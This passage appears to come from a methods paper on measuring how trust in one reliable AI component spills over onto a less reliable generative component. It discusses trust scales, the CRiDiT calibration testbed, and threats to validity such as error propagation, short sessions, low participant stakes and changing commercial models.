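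A newer scale for generative AI refers only to "AI" as a whole, so someone who trusts the lookup but doubts the model has no way to report it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed its 22 items with large samples in China and the United States. The items measure emotional trust, trust in competence, belief in the AI's good intentions, and perceived risk. Some, such as "AI is my close friend", would also be absurd for an order lookup. Researchers could adapt the competence items to each component, but Scharowski and colleagues warn that changing even one word of a questionnaire can change what it measures, so the new version should be tested first.

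Long questionnaires are also impractical when people must rate several components repeatedly. With two components, a 12-item questionnaire requires 24 answers each time. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale by McGrath and colleagues that would require only six. Scores on this scale changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted whether people intended to rely on it. Participants should also estimate how many of the next 20 outputs from each component will be right, since researchers can compare that estimate directly with the component's reliability.

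The timing of the questions also matters, because asking people to rate "the order lookup" and "the AI writer" reveals that the tool has two parts. If the questions come early, even the group without labels gets much of the information a label provides. It is safest to record all the behaviour before asking for ratings, or to ask only a random half of the participants for ratings along the way.

### Tracking the gap between trust and trustworthiness

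*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that monitors calibration during use. It keeps running scores from 0 to 1 for the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. The gap is trust minus trustworthiness, so a large positive gap means over-trust. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a researcher secretly inserted flaws into some answers.

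In one legal session, two flaws lowered the system's score from 0.925 to 0.730 and then to 0.492. The user's score did not fall after the first flaw, rose to 0.876, and dropped to 0.650 only after the second. Across all sessions, the user's score stayed the same after 16 of 25 flaws. It also stayed the same at 21 of 26 steps where the software had detected over-trust and the user saw only a standing warning to verify the output. Because there were so few people and no comparison group, we can learn more about the testbed than about users from these figures.

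The trustworthiness score is the weakest part. It began at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test called MMLU. Participants' scores began between 0.540 and 0.746, so the software classed all 15 of them as under-trusting before they had typed anything. The trustworthiness score then changed according to how serious the researchers judged each flaw to be.

A spillover experiment can avoid this because the researcher chooses how many outputs are wrong. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time. People who use it alone estimate 80%, and people who use it alongside a reliable lookup estimate 88%. The first group overestimates the model's accuracy by 5 points and the second by 13, so the lookup has added 8 points of misplaced trust. The researcher would calculate a separate gap between estimated and actual accuracy for the lookup, whereas CRiDiT has one gap for the whole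 chatbot.

CRiDiT also combines behaviour and opinion, with about 85% of the user's score coming from whether they accepted the output and 15% from their ratings. This may suit live monitoring, but it would hide a case in which a neighbouring component changed the user's ratings without changing their behaviour.

### Threats to validity

Some participants will not know which part of the system produced an output, and a label may help them only by correcting that mistake. To check for this, the researcher can show several outputs after the last task and ask where each came from. The main analysis should still include participants who answer wrongly, because dropping them would undo the random assignment. Labels help less attentive people answer correctly, so more of these people would remain in the labelled groups than in the others.

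Errors that pass from one part to another are harder to handle. In the data assistant, the generated summary is based on the database's output. If the summary is faithful 90% of the time and the researcher sets the database to be right only 70% of the time, about 63% of the final sentences will be right. People would then have good reason to accept fewer of them, and that drop would not be spillover. The mail-order tool avoids this problem by keeping the two parts separate, but is less realistic. A second experiment could give everyone identical answers from a data assistant and vary only whether the screen shows the database step. That would test whether a visible database makes a wrong query more believable, but not whether the database's past accuracy matters.

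Short sessions are another weakness. Participants spent a median of 17 minutes on the used-car study, while people may use an office database for years. Longer use could increase pull-up as the lookup builds a record, or reduce it as people discover the model's errors. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time. Measuring spillover in the first and tenth sessions over several weeks of use would show whether it rises or falls, provided that people learn of at least some of the errors.

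Most participants in this research also have little to lose. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and the used-car study paid participants £2.50 regardless of how well they judged. Pay should depend on accuracy, and accepting an error should cost participants more than checking. If one sentence in four is wrong and each accepted error costs 40p, accepting everything costs an average of 10p per sentence, so a check that takes 5p worth of time and catches most errors is worthwhile. Real customer service staff would be better participants, but recruiting 3,270 of them would be hard.

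Commercial models can change during a study. Researchers can avoid this by using saved outputs, which are more realistic than invented ones because they come from a real model, but participants then can't ask follow-up questions as they could with a live product. A researcher who uses a live model should record its version, give it the same test questions every day and run all six groups at the same time. If the no-lookup groups took part in March and the others in May, and the vendor improved the model in between, the remaining errors might be subtler. People would then accept more of them even if the lookup had no effect.
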